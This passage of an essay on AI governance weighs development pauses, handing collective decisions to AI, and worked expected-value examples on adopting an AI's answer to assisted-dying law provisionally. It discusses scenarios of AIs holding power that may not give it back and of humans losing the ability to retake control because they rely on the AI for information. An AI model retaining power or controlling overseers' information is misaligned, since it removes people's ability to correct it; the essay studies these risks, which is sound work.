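In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's model implies that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is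 slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues during the pause. The French convention's sessions lasted three days on average, so a six-week pause would make time for about one session. Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment, not public debate, but the estimate shows how little time for deliberation one developer can give society by pausing pretraining.

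Rules for the whole industry could provide more time. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, though such forecasts are very uncertain. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Four months is roughly as long as the French convention lasted, but far less time than the French parliament needed.

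Lifland wants many years of slowdown and thinks this probably requires an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter. If so, a country can't decide by itself how long to deliberate about advanced AI. It has more freedom over assisted dying, because another country's faster decision doesn't take away its choice.

### The way back from a handoff

One objection to a handoff is that people might never be able to undo it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control can become permanent too, and that people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. He does not see why it would be safer to start with humans in control and perhaps hand over to AIs later than to do the reverse. He adds that current models' answers already seem to show more concern about lock-in than most people have. Those answers are weak evidence of what the models would do with power.

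Keeping people in charge doesn't keep every option open. Slavery lasted for thousands of years under human rule, and a dictator with obedient AIs might hold power indefinitely. But giving AIs control first is riskier because it is harder to undo. People who keep control can still hand it over later, since the AIs will presumably still be capable of ruling. Returning to human rule after AIs take control would require AIs that will give up power and people who can still govern.

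Bentham's Bulldog proposes a legal route back, modelled on a constitutional convention, to meet the first need. But it conflicts with one of his favourite routes to a handoff, giving digital minds the vote. If digital minds outnumbered people, they would dominate any convention that included them, and excluding them would take away the rights that had justified the handoff.

The ability to take back control from an AI is harder to write into law than the right to do so. People would have to notice that the AI was deciding badly, agree on what to do, and then run the courts, budgets and power stations themselves. They might fail at the first step, because their information about how well the AI was governing would probably come from the AI itself. A country could keep some of this ability by having people decide a share of its questions without AI every year, and by rehearsing a return to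 human control. Regular practice would be expensive, but without it the legal right could become useless.

*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* recommends taking humans out of the loop slowly. AI would first help many people reason and coordinate, and they might later choose to hand power to it. Because people would have reflected before the handoff, less would depend on whether the AI reflects well afterwards.

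### Adopting an answer provisionally

Most collective value decisions are much easier to reverse than a handoff of those decisions to AI. A parliament can repeal a law on assisted dying, although it can't bring back a patient who died because the law was too loose or compensate one who died in pain because it was too strict. It could therefore adopt an AI's answer now and review it later, rather than accept that answer for good or wait until it reaches its own.

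In an invented example that runs for 50 years, the right law is worth one unit of value a year, and a wrong law or the old law is worth nothing. The AI's answer is right 90% of the time. A human decision made with AI help takes two years and is right 95% of the time.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the AI's answer for good | 0.90 × 50 | 45.0 |
| Wait two years, then decide | 0.95 × 48 | 45.6 |
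| Adopt the AI's answer, then review it after two years | 0.90 × 2 + 0.95 × 48 | 47.4 |

Provisional adoption is the best option because it provides two years of probable benefit and still leads to the better decision afterwards. But the review might never happen. If the chance of that is *q*, provisional adoption yields 47.4 − 2.4*q*, so waiting is better only if *q* is more than 75%.

That margin seems generous, but a review that merely approves the existing law also counts as no review. After two years, doctors will have learned the AI's rules and legislators will have other business. People who tend to follow an AI's advice may follow it again at the review.

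The margin also depends on the old law being worthless. If the old law is worth half as much as the right one, a wrong law does as much harm relative to it as the right law does good. Waiting then yields 46.6 and beats provisional adoption if *q* is more than one third. If the old law is already worth 0.9 a year, adopting the AI's answer gains nothing in the first two years, so any chance of a missed review favours waiting.

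Parliament could make a review more likely by having the law lapse after two years unless legislators renew it. In the original example, if the law lapsed for a year before parliament passed the right or wrong replacement, the country would lose 0.95, compared with 2.4 if it never reviewed the AI's law. But if a deadlocked parliament never replaced the law, the country would lose 45.6. Where deadlock is common, it would be safer to require a vote and keep the law in force until the vote takes place. MacAskill's *Better Futures* also discusses explicitly temporary commitments, which would suit agreements between countries as well as laws.

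If nobody can reverse the AI's answer, the review is useless. Provisional adoption then yields 45, the same as adopting the answer for good, and waiting yields 0.6 more. That advantage disappears if people take more than about two years and seven months to decide. France took almost four years, and a delay that long would reduce the value of waiting to less than 44. So even when a decision is permanent, slow deliberation can lose more value than it gains, unless the decision matters for much longer than 50 years.

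All these results assume that human review improves on the AI's answer, which nobody has shown for value questions. If the reviewed answer is also right only 90% of the time, waiting yields 43.2 and provisional adoption yields 45, the same as adopting the AI's answer for good. If review lowers accuracy to 85%, waiting yields 40.8 and provisional adoption 42.6, so the best policy is to adopt the AI's answer for good, which still yields 45.

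Reaching 95% would take considerable skill. In the earlier veto example, people are right 70% of the time on their own. When they disagreed with the AI, they would have to overrule about 90% of its errors but only about 5% of its correct answers. Two years of experience with the law would help, because people would then know how many patients had applied, whom doctors had refused, and which safeguards had failed.

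The AI would have that experience too, and by then a better model would probably be available. If the newer AI could raise the reliability to 95% without human help, it could do the review and the arithmetic would be the same. The example is therefore a strong argument for keeping an answer open to revision. It gives people a reason to do the revising themselves only if they would notice errors that the newer AI would miss, or if reaching the answer themselves has value of its own.
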